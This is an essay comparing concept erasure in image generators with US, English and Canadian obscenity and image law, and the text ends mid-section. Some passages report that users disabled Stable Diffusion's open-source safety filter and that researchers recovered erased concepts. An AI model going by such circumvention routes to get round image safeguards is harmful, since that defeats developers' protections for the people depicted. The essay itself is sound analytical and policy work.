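# Context-dependent harm in law and the limits of erasing concepts from image generators

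## What an image generator learns and what erasing a concept means

Concept erasure is a family of techniques that change a trained image generator so that it no longer produces a chosen kind of content. Researchers have tried it on painters' styles, objects such as cars, celebrities' faces and nudity. Part of the motive is legal, since some of the pictures people make with these systems are against the law, and a generator that cannot produce a kind of picture cannot produce the unlawful examples of it. But legislators and courts seldom forbid every picture of a given kind.

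The law can treat nearly identical pictures of a bare breast very differently, depending on how they are used and whom they show. A cancer charity might print one in a leaflet to show readers what dimpled skin looks like, an art teacher might hand it out in a life-drawing class, and a pornographic website might put it behind a paywall. An office worker might use an image generator to add a colleague's face, then send the result around the office with her name attached. Apart from the face, the four pictures could match almost pixel for pixel, and software that detects nudity would probably flag them all. Few legal systems would penalise the charity or the teacher. In the United States, the pornographic website may show the picture to adults unless it is obscene under the Supreme Court's three-part Miller test from 1973. Sharing the fake is a crime in a growing number of places because the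 colleague is a real, recognisable person who did not agree to it.

The generator takes in a line of text and returns a picture, without necessarily receiving any of those facts. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) put the output of that company's tools alone at 4 billion images a week.

### From noise to a picture

Most leading text-to-image systems are diffusion models trained on captioned images. In *i1*, Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026) built one from public data and published the recipe. For their experiments, they combined twelve datasets containing 168 million images and had another AI model write a one-paragraph description of each image.

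During training, the software adds random visual noise, like the static on an old television, to a picture and passes the noisy version to a neural network along with the caption. The network then estimates the noise. Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, write the error as ‖n − Φ(z, c)‖², where n is the added noise, z the noisy picture, c the caption in numerical form and Φ the network. After each round, the software adjusts the network's parameters, also called weights, to make that error a little smaller. The finished i1 model has 3 billion parameters. A standard test run during its development took 500,000 rounds of 512 pictures each.

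A network can separate noise from a picture only if its weights reflect what pictures with such captions usually look like. The software can therefore run the process in reverse to generate a picture. It starts from pure noise, subtracts part of the noise that the network predicts, and repeats. Zeng and colleagues used 250 steps in their experiments, while a fast version of the widely available model FLUX.1 needs one to four, according to the University of Virginia's *image generation guide*. The result is a new picture, which need not copy any picture in the training set.

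The prompt steers every step. A text encoder turns the words into numbers, and "attention" layers in the network link parts of the emerging picture to the words that bear on them. The software usually strengthens the effect by having the network predict the noise twice, with the prompt and without it, and exaggerating the difference:

guided prediction = prediction without prompt + α × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

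Setting α above 1 makes the picture follow the prompt more closely. Reversing the sign in the same calculation pushes the picture away from the prompt, and several erasure methods rely on this.

Researchers have done much of their erasure work on Stable Diffusion, an openly released model from 2022. Like most current systems, it works on a compressed version of the picture. Newer systems tend to use a different network, the diffusion transformer, and a training method called flow matching, which learns a more direct path from noise to picture. Others generate an image piece by piece, the way a chatbot generates text. Results from Stable Diffusion therefore may not fully apply to the systems most people use now.

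### What a concept is

*Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025) defines a concept as a meaningful unit that a model can generate. Its examples include the Eiffel Tower, Van Gogh's *Starry Night*, freedom, violence and nudity. In practice, a concept is any kind of content a user can prompt for, and an engineer specifies it with words or example images.

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) point out in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* that an image generator may learn a concept such as nudity from a large and unknown part of its training data. The model doesn't store the concept in a separate, labelled place. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) give an example involving Mickey Mouse in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*. The developers of CommonCanvas, an image generator, trained it only on images with Creative Commons licences, so it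 had no unlicensed Disney artwork to learn from. It could still draw a recognisable Mickey because the licensed images included people's personal photographs of Disney characters.

Some concepts can be roughly located within the network. Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, measured how strongly the words of a prompt affected the picture at each block of layers. They then gave the most influential blocks a neutral prompt, such as "a character walking through a desert" in place of "the Batman walking through a desert", and checked whether Batman vanished. In the PixArt-α model, four blocks were enough to account for the styles of about 80% of the artists they tested, but Van Gogh's took around twelve. In FLUX, celebrities and copyrighted characters depended on a few blocks far more than animals did. Even a well-localised concept depends on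 blocks that the model also uses for other things.

A concept in an image generator is better pictured as a region of associations with no sharp edge. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, compared the noise that Stable Diffusion predicts for five related words. The predictions for "nudity" and "naked" were similar, while those for "sexual", "erotic" and "impure" differed greatly from both. When the team erased "nudity" with the method of Gandikota and colleagues, the predictions for "nudity" and "naked" shifted considerably and those for the other three hardly moved. The altered model still produced nude images for about a fifth of a set of test prompts, all of which had produced them in the original model. Erasing a word therefore does not erase everything a viewer would describe with it. Somebody has to decide how far the region extends, and the captions that shaped it did not follow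 any statute's definitions.

Erasure also depends on concepts being at least partly separable inside the model, an assumption that Xie and colleagues state explicitly. The findings on blocks suggest that this assumption holds better for some concepts than for others.

### Four places to intervene

Developers who want to block a kind of picture can act on the training data, the model's weights, the guidance during generation, or the prompts and finished images.

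Filtering the training data is the most direct approach and requires the most computing. The makers of Stable Diffusion filtered explicit images out of the training data for version 2.0, and training it took 150,000 hours of processor time. Gandikota and colleagues ran 4,703 test prompts through versions 1.4 and 2.0. A nudity detector found exposed body parts in 796 images from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0, so the filtering roughly halved the number of such images. Exhaustive filtering of web-scale collections remains difficult, according to *VisualErase* (2026), and a developer who discovers a gap in the filtering after training has to retrain the model from scratch.

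Concept erasure, in the strict sense, means changing the model's weights. An engineer trains the finished model a little further, or edits some of its parameters directly, so that a prompt for the unwanted concept produces something else. Gandikota and colleagues erased a concept with only 1,000 small updates and no new pictures.

Guidance during generation uses the reversed arithmetic described above to push the picture away from the unwanted concept at each step. It does not change the model's weights. Kim and Qi count this as concept erasure too, but it is clearer to keep the term for methods that change the weights.

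Filters work outside the model and do not change it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a policy check before a request reaches the generator, a monitor that examines text and images going in, and an output filter that examines the finished picture before the user sees it. OpenAI tested the release's two models, Sunburst and Flare, with prompts designed to break its rules on sexual content. With Sunburst, the system blocked 89.1% of the prompts, answered 10.4% with a harmless image and let a violation through in 0.52%. With Flare, it let a violation through in 1.04%. These are good results for stopping violations, but they don't measure how many cancer leaflets the same filters would block, because every prompt was an attempt to get a forbidden image.

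Researchers who work on erasure usually justify it by pointing to the weaknesses of the alternatives. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) makes the usual argument that retraining costs too much and that users can easily get around output filters. How easily users can get around a filter depends a great deal on who is running the model.

### Removal, suppression and open weights

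Bogen and colleagues, who are computer scientists and lawyers, distinguish two goals that researchers on "machine unlearning" often conflate. Removal takes data out before training so that it cannot influence the weights. Suppression makes certain outputs less likely after training, but the model may still be able to produce them. Concept erasure, despite its name, is a form of suppression, as are guidance and filters.

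Removing a concept from the training data and suppressing it in the trained model cannot replace each other. As CommonCanvas shows, removal may fail to prevent an output because a model generalises from the data that remains. Suppression can leave the underlying associations in place. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, compared seven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and found that some mostly steer the model around a concept, while others do deeper damage to its ability to produce it. The deeper methods also did more damage to unrelated concepts. A classifier recognised these concepts in 75% of the images made for them after one of the shallowest edits, compared with about 52% after two of the most thorough.

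The distinction matters most in practice for models with open weights, meaning parameters that anyone can download, run and alter. One of the FLUX.1 models has 12 billion parameters and a permissive licence, and the University of Virginia guide lists about 16 gigabytes of graphics memory as enough for a compressed version, so a hobbyist could run it. Zeng and colleagues note that many leading developers publish the weights but not the training recipe, so outsiders often cannot check which data the developer used or filtered out.

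A company that runs its own model can put filters around it and keep updating them. Once the weights are public, users can run the model without those filters. The first release of Stable Diffusion came with a filter for explicit images, but users could switch it off because the code was public too. Bogen and colleagues observe that an open-weight model cannot include such safeguards by itself, so whoever builds a service on it has to add them. Only changes to the training data or the weights become part of the model that users download.

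This is the best argument for erasure. Gandikota and colleagues also claimed that users could not circumvent it even with access to the weights, but Lu and colleagues later recovered erased concepts from models altered by that method. Still, erasure that takes some skill to undo is a stronger barrier than a filter that a user can delete. It also applies to every user. A hosted service could in principle give a verified hospital different settings from an anonymous account, but a hospital that downloads an erased model gets the same weights as everyone else.

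### Overbroad targets and spillover

Every erasure has a target set of concepts it is meant to remove and a preserve set of concepts it is meant to leave intact. There are two ways an erasure can stop the generator from making lawful pictures.

An overbroad target is a concept that covers lawful images as well as unlawful ones. If a developer erases "nudity" to prevent fakes of real colleagues, the generator can no longer make the picture for the cancer leaflet either. The method has done what the developer asked, because that picture also falls under "nudity".

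Spillover is damage to concepts that were not meant to be erased. When Gandikota and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style by altering layers that do not depend directly on the prompt, parts of his style also disappeared from pictures in the styles of other artists. Altering only the layers that depend directly on the prompt kept the spillover small.

As that repair suggests, spillover is an engineering problem, and better methods can reduce it. They cannot preserve the leaflet if the target is too broad, because even a perfectly precise erasure of nudity would remove it. To keep the leaflet and lose the fake, a system would need information about how people will use the picture. Bogen and colleagues make this point about copyright, where a parody may be lawful and a close copy may not, and generative systems typically lack the context needed to tell them apart. The four pictures of a breast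 present the same difficulty, with more at stake for the person in the last one.

Can erasing a visual concept from an image generator substitute for legal rules that depend on who made an image, for whom, why and with whose consent? Where it cannot, when is the harm that erasure prevents serious enough to justify also losing lawful medical, artistic and educational images?

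## How United States obscenity law weighs audience, setting and value

The First Amendment bars the government from suppressing most speech, and courts count pictures as speech. Sexual pictures of adults are protected unless they are obscene, and a state may punish people for selling or mailing those that are. American judges took about a century to settle on a test for telling obscene works from merely explicit ones, and applying it usually requires evidence beyond the picture itself.

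### From the most susceptible reader to the average one

American courts first judged obscenity by an English rule. In the 1860s the bookseller Henry Scott faced charges over *The Confessional Unmasked*, a lewd anti-Catholic pamphlet. Revolutions in Communication's *Obscenity*, an online history, reports that Benjamin Hicklin, a London official, ruled for Scott because Scott had meant to argue about religion, not to corrupt anyone. Chief Justice Alexander Cockburn overturned that ruling in 1868, holding that the purpose was irrelevant and that the test was whether the material tended "to deprave and corrupt those whose minds are open to such immoral influences".

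Under the Hicklin rule, an American prosecutor could base a case on how isolated passages would affect a child or another impressionable reader. The campaigner Anthony Comstock persuaded Congress in 1873 to ban the mailing of sexual material, including information about contraception and venereal disease. Ten years later he seized a reproduction of Alexandre Cabanel's painting *The Birth of Venus* from a New York gallery.

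A developer who erases nudity from an image generator because some users may be children or may mean harm comes fairly close to applying the Hicklin rule. The developer limits everyone based on the most worrying user, regardless of the larger work a picture was for.

Judge John Woolsey broke with the rule in 1933 when deciding whether James Joyce's novel *Ulysses* was obscene. He considered the whole book and its effect on an average person, and an appeals court agreed with him. The Supreme Court adopted both changes in *Roth v. United States* (1957). Jurors now had to decide whether an average person, applying the community's current standards, would find that the dominant theme of the whole work appealed to "prurient interest", which roughly means a shameful or morbid interest in sex. These changes protected serious books from condemnation over a few pages and adults from a standard designed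 for children.

The Court still upheld Roth's conviction, reasoning that the First Amendment does not protect obscenity because it has no redeeming social importance. In 1966, in a case about the eighteenth-century novel *Fanny Hill*, three justices turned that reasoning into a requirement that prosecutors prove a book "utterly without redeeming social value". In *Miller v. California* (1973), Chief Justice Warren Burger complained that this required prosecutors to prove a negative, which he thought virtually impossible. By then, no majority had agreed on a standard since *Roth*. The Court had reversed 31 convictions because at least five justices, each using a personal test, found the material protected.

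### The Miller test part by part

Miller had mailed five brochures advertising sex books and a film to a restaurant in Newport Beach, California. The manager opened the envelope with his mother, and neither of them had asked for it. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court used his case to set out a new test. A work is obscene only if all three of these are true:

1. An average person, judging by the community's current standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to prurient interest.
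2. The work shows or describes sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and state law specifically defines that conduct.
3. The work as a whole has no serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

The third part made prosecution easier because a trace of social value would no longer protect a work. The second part was partly a concession to publishers. It limited the law to what Burger called "hard core" sexual conduct and required legislatures to specify that conduct in advance.

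Jurors apply community standards to the first two parts. Burger saw no reason why people in Maine or Mississippi should have to accept public displays that people in Las Vegas or New York City tolerate. Miller's jury had applied California's standards. In *Jenkins v. Georgia* (1974), the Supreme Court held that a judge need not tell jurors which community's standards to apply.

*Jenkins* also limited what jurors can find offensive. A Georgia jury had convicted a cinema manager for showing *Carnal Knowledge*, a 1971 film about the sex lives of two college friends. The justices watched the film and reversed the conviction. It contained some nudity and implied sex, but the camera did not dwell on the characters' bodies during the sex scenes. "Nudity alone is not enough" to make a work obscene, Justice William Rehnquist wrote. He added that a conviction over a picture of a woman's bare midriff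 could not stand even if every juror voted for it.

This matters for erasure because "nudity" is one of the concepts researchers most often try to erase. Under *Jenkins*, a picture that shows a naked adult and nothing more cannot be obscene. The cancer leaflet and the life-drawing handout are therefore not obscene under the second part of the test, and nobody has to consider whether they have value. Nudity is still relevant to obscenity, since Burger's examples of what a state could prohibit included "lewd exhibition of the genitals", but somebody has to judge whether an exhibition is lewd.

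The standard for the third part comes from the Supreme Court's *Pope v. Illinois* (1987). Attendants at two adult bookstores in Rockford, Illinois, were prosecuted for selling magazines to detectives, and the trial judges told the juries to assess the magazines' value as ordinary adults in Illinois would. The Supreme Court held that jurors should instead ask whether a reasonable person would find serious value in the whole work, a standard that does not vary by community. Justice Byron White added in a footnote that a work may meet this standard even if only a minority of people see value in it. A picture can therefore offend every community in a state and still have constitutional protection. In *Miller*, Burger's example of a work with serious value was the medical textbook, which needs graphic illustrations to train doctors.

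Appeal judges can also reconsider a jury's verdict for themselves when it raises a constitutional question, as they did in *Jenkins*.

### Neighbouring text, marketing and audience

The phrase "taken as a whole" can determine the outcome of a case about a single picture. In May 1968 the Wisconsin underground newspaper *Kaleidoscope* reported that police had arrested one of its photographers for possessing obscene material. Beside the story, it printed two small photographs of a naked couple embracing and described them as similar to those the police had seized. A court sentenced the publisher, Kois, to a year in a reformatory for the pictures and another year for a sexually explicit poem in a later issue.

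In *Kois v. Wisconsin* (1972), the Supreme Court reversed both convictions. The justices found that the photographs were relevant to the article and that the article was more than an excuse to print them. They treated the poem's placement among ten others on a two-page spread as some evidence that it was an attempt at serious art. They also warned that a token quotation from Voltaire at the front of an obscene book would not protect it.

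Marketing can count against a work in the same way. The Supreme Court's *Ginzburg v. United States* (1966) concerned three publications, including *The Housewife's Handbook on Selective Promiscuity*, a woman's account of her sexual experiences. She first printed the book herself and advertised it to members of medical and psychiatric associations. She sold more than 12,000 copies without interference from the Post Office, and several witnesses testified that the book helped them in their professional work.

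Ralph Ginzburg then bought the rights and advertised the book to the general public, emphasizing sex. His business had applied for mailing privileges for a magazine he published at two Pennsylvania villages named Intercourse and Blue Ball. The trial judge convicted him, and the Supreme Court upheld the conviction five to four. The prosecutor had admitted that there would have been no case over the *Handbook* if Ginzburg had sold it only to physicians. Justice William Brennan reasoned that a buyer who has been promised titillation will look for it, and that a seller's advertising helps to show whether the value he claims in court is "pretense or reality".

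Nobody could have told the doctors' copies from Ginzburg's by reading them. Brennan confined the principle to close cases, so advertising could not make an innocuous book obscene. The decision is still troubling. Justice Hugo Black objected that neither Ginzburg nor anyone else could have known that selling the material was a crime, and Ginzburg was sentenced to five years in prison.

The customer's age can also affect whether material is legally obscene, a principle lawyers call variable obscenity. In *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Sam Ginsberg, a Long Island shopkeeper, for selling "girlie" magazines to a 16-year-old boy. The Court accepted that the magazines were "not obscene for adults", and Ginsberg could still sell them to anyone aged 17 or over.

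Finally, the law distinguishes between keeping obscene material and distributing it. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state cannot punish someone merely for possessing obscene material at home. The federal Seventh Circuit confirmed that this rule still binds lower courts in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), a case about AI-generated images. *Stanley* does not protect a person who sells or posts the material. Obscenity law has the least reach when someone runs an open-weight model on a home computer and keeps the results private, but erasure applies there just as it does anywhere else.

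### Keeping sexual material from children online

Congress tried to extend the protection of children to the internet with the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which made it a crime to send minors "indecent" material or to display "patently offensive" sexual material where they could find it. The Supreme Court struck down those provisions in *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), partly because they made no exception for works of value. The New York law in *Ginsberg* had applied only to material without redeeming social importance for minors, so it would not have covered a sex-education book. The justices concluded that the federal Act, by contrast, covered a great deal of material with serious educational or other value, including artistic nudes and discussions of safe sex.

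The government's lawyers replied that "patently offensive" came from the Miller test. The Court answered that a three-part test can be acceptable even if one of its parts would not be acceptable alone. The same objection applies to erasing a sexual concept from a generator, because at best the developer reproduces the second part of the Miller test, which concerns what the picture shows, and leaves out the part about value.

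States have also tried to keep minors from seeing sexual material online by requiring age checks. A 2023 Texas law requires a commercial website to verify that visitors are adults if more than a third of its content is sexual material harmful to minors. The law's definition of such material excludes works that have serious value for minors. The Supreme Court upheld the age checks by six votes to three in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* in June 2025.

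The majority's reasoning depended on adults still being able to see the material. *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton*, a comment on the case in the *Harvard Law Review*, traces the argument from Justice Clarence Thomas's starting principles that a state may not deny adults material that is obscene only for minors, but may keep it from minors. The power to keep it from minors includes the power to check ages. An age check burdens adults only incidentally, so the law had to pass only "intermediate scrutiny", which meant that Texas needed an important aim and could not burden substantially more speech than the aim required. Thomas distinguished *Reno* by treating the 1996 Act as a ban that applied to adults as well as children, with age verification available only as a defence.

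Justice Elena Kagan agreed that Texas could keep children away from pornography, but objected that the law burdened adults because of what they wanted to view. She would have applied "strict scrutiny", which would have required Texas to show that it restricted no more adult speech than necessary. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025) notes that the majority used a less demanding test than the Court had applied to a similar federal law in 2004. The digital-rights group EFF called the decision "a direct blow to the free speech rights of adults" and warned that age checks threaten adults' anonymity and the security of their data.

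These burdens are real, but an adult who accepts them gets the picture. An erased generator gives adults and children the same restricted output. If a state required such erasure, the requirement would likely conflict with the first of Thomas's principles whenever the missing pictures were obscene only for minors. A company can choose to erase the same material because the First Amendment restricts governments, not private developers. Obscenity law therefore allows a developer to erase nudity but gives little support to the claim that the law requires it.

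### What is the whole work when a generator returns one image?

The Miller test judges a work as a whole, which suits a book or a film that is complete by the time anyone prosecutes its seller. An image generator returns a single picture, and the user may not yet have decided what to do with it. "The work as a whole" could therefore mean at least three things: the picture alone, the picture together with the prompt and any conversation around it, or whatever the user eventually makes from it.

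The simplest choice is to treat the picture alone as the work, and this will often be right, since a photograph or painting can be a complete work. If it shows only nudity, it is not obscene under *Jenkins*, whatever its context. Pictures of sexual conduct are harder to judge alone. An illustration for a textbook on sexual medicine might look worthless, or even obscene, without the chapter that explains it. *Kois* is the nearest precedent, but it does not resolve the question. The Supreme Court found that the article protected the photographs and declined to say whether Wisconsin could have banned them by themselves.

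The prompt adds some evidence of purpose. Someone who asks for an illustration after spending an hour drafting a nursing course with a chatbot has given fairly convincing evidence of what the picture is for, while just typing "for a medical textbook" is a token justification, more like the quotation from Voltaire. Under the approach in *Ginzburg*, a court would compare the stated purpose with how the person later presented the picture to others, but the generator has to produce or refuse the picture before that evidence exists.

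If a prosecutor charges someone with distributing the picture, the work to be judged as a whole is probably the finished leaflet, film or web page. It's what the audience receives, and it corresponds to the newspaper in *Kois*. It is also the least useful choice for a developer, who must decide whether to allow the picture before the finished work exists. A hosted service could at least consider the conversation, but someone who erases a concept from the weights must decide before there is a user or a prompt.

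### Vagueness, local standards and taste

Many judges have thought the Miller test a bad one, largely because it relies on context. Justice William Douglas, dissenting in *Miller*, called it monstrous to jail people for breaking standards they "cannot understand, construe, and apply". He proposed that no one should face prosecution over a work until a civil court had declared it obscene. Brennan, who had written the opinions in *Roth* and *Ginzburg*, had concluded by then that no definition could separate obscene material from protected speech clearly enough.

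Burger answered that a seller of hard-core material has fair warning if state law lists the conduct it covers. He accepted that two juries might disagree about the same work, but said this can happen under any criminal law. His answer looks optimistic given the facts of *Pope*. Justice John Paul Stevens pointed out that the two defendants were part-time clerks in shops with large signs outside, one of them advertising the biggest selection of adult merchandise in northern Illinois. The clerks could reasonably have assumed that the police would have closed the shops if the stock were illegal.

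*Jenkins* supports both sides. The Supreme Court corrected a bad verdict against a cinema manager, but the case had to go that far even though the film he showed had already played in 29 Georgia towns and appeared on many critics' lists of the year's best.

Erasing a concept from an image generator offers little of the certainty that the law lacks. Li and colleagues found that erasing "nudity" from Stable Diffusion hardly affected the model's response to "erotic". A developer who relied on erasure would replace a vague legal phrase with a vague region inside a network, and no court could review where the boundary fell.

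Brennan argued in a 1964 case that local standards would deter sellers from distributing a work anywhere, for fear of the strictest town. Burger replied that a national standard would be at least as restrictive, because it would remove material from places where people accepted it. The internet has strengthened Brennan's argument. A website is available in every town at once, and the justices in *Reno* worried that the community most likely to take offence would set the standard for the whole country. The *Harvard Law Review* comment notes that community standards have become hard to determine and that it is now unclear what would count as obscene.

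A downloadable model raises the same problem for developers. Users in Las Vegas and rural Mississippi download the same weights, so any erasure imposes a single standard on both places. Burger rejected "the absolutism of imposed uniformity" for the states' lawmakers and juries, and he might also have objected to a software company imposing it.

The third complaint is that judges and jurors are bad at assessing art. Justice Antonin Scalia joined the majority in *Pope* but thought an objective assessment of artistic value "quite impossible", since accomplished people have found art in a copy of a soup can. He thought litigating about taste was as useless as arguing about it, and suggested that the Court reconsider *Miller*. Stevens would have protected any work in which some reasonable people could find serious value. Scalia replied that some reasonable person always could, so the test would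 protect everything.

Justice Harry Blackmun gave the best defence of the rule. He read the majority's opinion as preventing the public at large from dictating to art critics, literary scholars or scientists what they may find valuable. On that reading, even a minority view among reasonable people might protect a work from being found obscene. If he was right, the rule's uncertainty tends to favour the artist, though this helps more on appeal than when a gallery owner is deciding whether to risk a trial.

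### Bills to redefine obscenity

Senator Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, wants to replace much of the test by statute. His office argued in *Sen. Lee Introduces the Interstate Obscenity Definition Act* (2022) that the current definition "runs into serious challenges when applied to the internet". When he reintroduced the bill on 8 May 2025, his office blamed "hazy and unenforceable legal definitions" for the spread of extreme pornography in a statement titled *Lee Bill Establishes Obscenity Definition Across States*.

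The U.S. Senate's *Interstate Obscenity Definition Act* (2025) would add a definition of obscene images to federal communications law. The definition would cover depictions of sexual acts, sexual contact or lewd exhibition of the genitals that have "the objective intent to arouse, titillate, or gratify". It keeps the requirement that the work as a whole lack serious value, but leaves out community standards and patent offensiveness. A separate clause would remove the words "with intent to abuse, threaten, or harass another person" from an existing offence of sending obscene material, so a sender who meant no harm could also commit it.

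Free-speech advocates have objected to the bill, and The Salt Lake Tribune's *Sen. Mike Lee's obscenity bill could set the stage for a nationwide…* (2025) raised the possibility of pornography bans in every state. The bill would probably make much ordinary pornography easier to prosecute, since prosecutors would no longer have to show that it offends community standards. It would also face an obvious constitutional challenge, because the Supreme Court in *Miller* treated patent offensiveness as a limit on what legislatures may prohibit, and Congress cannot remove that limit by statute. The cancer leaflet would still be lawful under Lee's definition, both because it has serious value and because it is not designed to arouse.

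In June 2026, the *Interstate Obscenity Definition Act* page on the bill tracker LegiList still listed the bill's latest action as its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day Lee introduced it. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

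## Statutes that exempt art, medicine, education and reporting

American judges developed the Miller test case by case, while legislators in Britain, Canada, Germany and the European Union have written much of the context into the rules. Some statutes include an image's purpose or audience in the definition of what is prohibited. A statute may also add a purpose exception, which makes an otherwise prohibited image lawful when it serves art, medicine, education, reporting or a similar end.

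### The likely audience in England and Wales

The British Parliament kept the Hicklin rule's phrase "deprave and corrupt" in the *Obscene Publications Act 1959* but changed whose corruption counts. An article is obscene if its effect, taken as a whole, tends to deprave and corrupt the people "likely, having regard to all relevant circumstances, to read, see or hear" it. A tendency to corrupt one impressionable reader is no longer enough, because the material must affect a significant proportion of its audience, as the writers' charity English PEN notes in *The protection of public health and morals*.

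The audience depends on how the article will circulate. If police seize stock kept for sale, the magistrates must assume that copies would reach people in whatever way is likely given where the police found the stock, "but in no other manner". The same box of explicit photographs could have one audience in a medical bookseller's storeroom and another in a sex shop. A court trying a publisher must ignore what other people later did with the article, unless the publisher could reasonably have expected it.

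A newly generated picture has no audience yet. If the user only keeps it, the Act does not apply, because it covers publishing an obscene article or having one to publish for gain. If the user sends it to someone, the test depends partly on who is likely to see it.

A magazine is easier to condemn as obscene than a novel, because it consists of distinct items and one obscene item is enough to condemn the whole. Serious essays would therefore not necessarily save an explicit photograph printed beside them. The US Supreme Court was more lenient in *Kois*, and counted the neighbouring article and poems in the publisher's favour.

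Section 4 protects the publisher of an obscene article who proves that publication benefits the public by serving "science, literature, art or learning", or something else that matters to people generally. Both sides may call experts on the article's merits. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance, *Obscene Publications*, the defence matters only once the prosecution has proved the tendency to deprave and corrupt. An English publisher has to prove that a work has enough value, whereas in the United States the prosecutor must show that it lacks serious value.

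The best-known trial under the Act came in 1960, when prosecutors charged Penguin Books over its paperback of D. H. Lawrence's novel *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Penguin called 35 witnesses, including literary critics and a bishop, and the jury acquitted. Jurors do not give reasons, so nobody knows whether they thought the book harmless or thought its merit outweighed the harm.

Films have their own version of the defence, which covers "drama, opera, ballet or any other art", literature and learning, but not science, so the maker of an explicit surgical training film would have to rely on "learning". In *DPP v Jordan* (1976), the House of Lords refused to let a seller use the defence by arguing that pornography is therapeutic for its buyers.

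### A film and a clip from it

Parliament took a different approach in the *Criminal Justice and Immigration Act 2008*, which made it a crime merely to possess an "extreme pornographic image". The court considers what the image shows and why someone apparently made it. The likely audience is irrelevant because a person can commit the offence without showing the image to anyone.

Under the *Criminal Justice and Immigration Act 2008*, an extreme image explicitly and realistically portrays one of a list of acts. The list originally covered acts that threaten a person's life, acts likely to cause serious injury to the breasts, genitals or anus, sexual interference with a corpse, and sex with animals. By February 2026 it also covered rape and other non-consensual penetration. The image must also be grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise obscene, and a reasonable viewer must think that the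 people or animals in it are real. It can be "produced by any means", so a photorealistic picture from a generator could qualify.

Possessing such an image is an offence only if it is also pornographic, meaning it is reasonable to assume that someone made it "solely or principally for the purpose of sexual arousal". If the image belongs to a series, the court considers the series as the accused possessed it. For example, the statute says that an image that would seem pornographic alone may not be if it is an integral part of a story that, as a whole, is not meant to arouse.

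Certified films have stronger protection. Works classified by the British Board of Film Classification (BBFC), which issues age ratings, fall outside the offence, as the BBFC notes in *Other Legislation*. For example, a man who keeps a complete classified drama on his laptop commits no offence, even if it contains a realistic scene of sexual violence. He loses the exemption if he cuts out that scene and saves it in a folder of pornographic clips, and the only reasonable assumption is that he extracted it solely or principally for sexual arousal, according to the *Criminal Justice and Immigration Act 2008 Explanatory Notes*. The same applies to a single still.

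To convict him, a prosecutor would still have to prove that the clip is extreme and pornographic. But the series he possesses no longer includes the story that might have explained the scene. A lecturer who cuts the same scene for a class on film censorship keeps the exemption, even though her clip is identical to his.

The statute also protects anyone who had a legitimate reason for having the image, and anyone who received it without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. People who took part in the acts have a further defence if nobody suffered non-consensual harm, though it does not cover sex with animals. If two people had the same file and only one of them had taken part in the acts, only that person could use this defence.

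Parliament could write a simple exemption for classified films because the BBFC had already assessed them. A generated picture has no certificate, so a director who uses a generator to storyboard the violent scene would have to rely on the rule about series or prove a legitimate reason. The exemption can fairly be criticised for leaving artists who never submit work for classification in the same position.

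A short list of acts does help anyone who wants to enforce the law with software, because it is much narrower than "nudity". An engineer who managed to erase only those acts would lose far fewer lawful pictures, but the storyboard would still be one of those lost.

Parliament repeated the exclusion for classified works in the *Coroners and Justice Act 2009*, whose section 62 covers sexual images of children that are not photographs and do not look like photographs, such as drawings. According to the Act's official notes, the image must again appear to have been made solely or mainly for sexual arousal. The exclusion also stops applying when someone extracts an image from a classified work for that purpose. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* extends the exclusion to a new offence concerning image generators, but the offence had not come into force by August 2026.

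### Harm and artistic need in Canada

Until 1959, Canadian law also defined obscene material by its tendency to corrupt morals, according to a York University course text. Parliament then added the definition that is still in the Government of Canada's *Criminal Code* (1985). A publication is obscene if a dominant characteristic is the "undue exploitation of sex", alone or combined with crime, horror, cruelty or violence.

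The outcome depends on whether the exploitation is undue, which Canadian judges had long decided by community standards. According to a Government of Canada background paper, this meant what Canadians would not tolerate other Canadians seeing, regardless of what they would tolerate seeing themselves.

The Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Butler and McCord* (1992) tied that standard to harm. Donald Butler had sold and rented hard-core videos from a shop in Winnipeg. Justice John Sopinka accepted that the law limited freedom of expression, but upheld it as a justified way to prevent harm to society, particularly to women. The Court ordered a new trial. As Moon (1993) notes, Sopinka treated the statutory definition as an "exhaustive test", so judges could not use the old idea of corruption.

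Under Sopinka's approach, explicit sex combined with violence is almost always undue. Explicit sex that is degrading or dehumanising may be undue if it creates a substantial risk of harm. Other explicit sex is generally lawful unless children took part in making it. The government needed only a "reasoned apprehension" of harm, not scientific proof.

Under Canada's "internal necessities" test, a work that seems obscene may still be lawful if the sexual content is essential to a wider artistic purpose rather than the main object of the work. Justice Sopinka wanted any doubt resolved in favour of the artist. The test would be much harder to apply to a single generated frame than to a finished film, because a judge can seldom tell from one frame what the film requires.

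Canada also has a defence for acts that served the public good and did not extend beyond what served it. The accused's motives are irrelevant, so a bookseller interested only in profit could still rely on the defence if the sale met both conditions.

Critics of *Butler* predicted, with good reason, that officials would use the harm test against gay and lesbian material. In *Little Sisters Book and Art Emporium v. Canada* (2000), the Supreme Court of Canada found that customs officers had discriminated against a gay and lesbian bookshop in Vancouver when they inspected its imports. A test that depends on context gives officials discretion, which they may use badly. Erasing a concept from an image generator treats all users alike, but only by denying the picture to all of them, and whoever chooses the concept can also be prejudiced.

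### From the value of the work to the conduct of its owner

Canada has a separate defence for sexual images of children, and Parliament later shifted the relevant context from the work to the person who has it. The original version exempted material with "artistic merit or an educational, scientific or medical purpose". Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin interpreted that version in *R. v. Sharpe* (2001), a Supreme Court of Canada case about a man charged with possessing stories and photographs.

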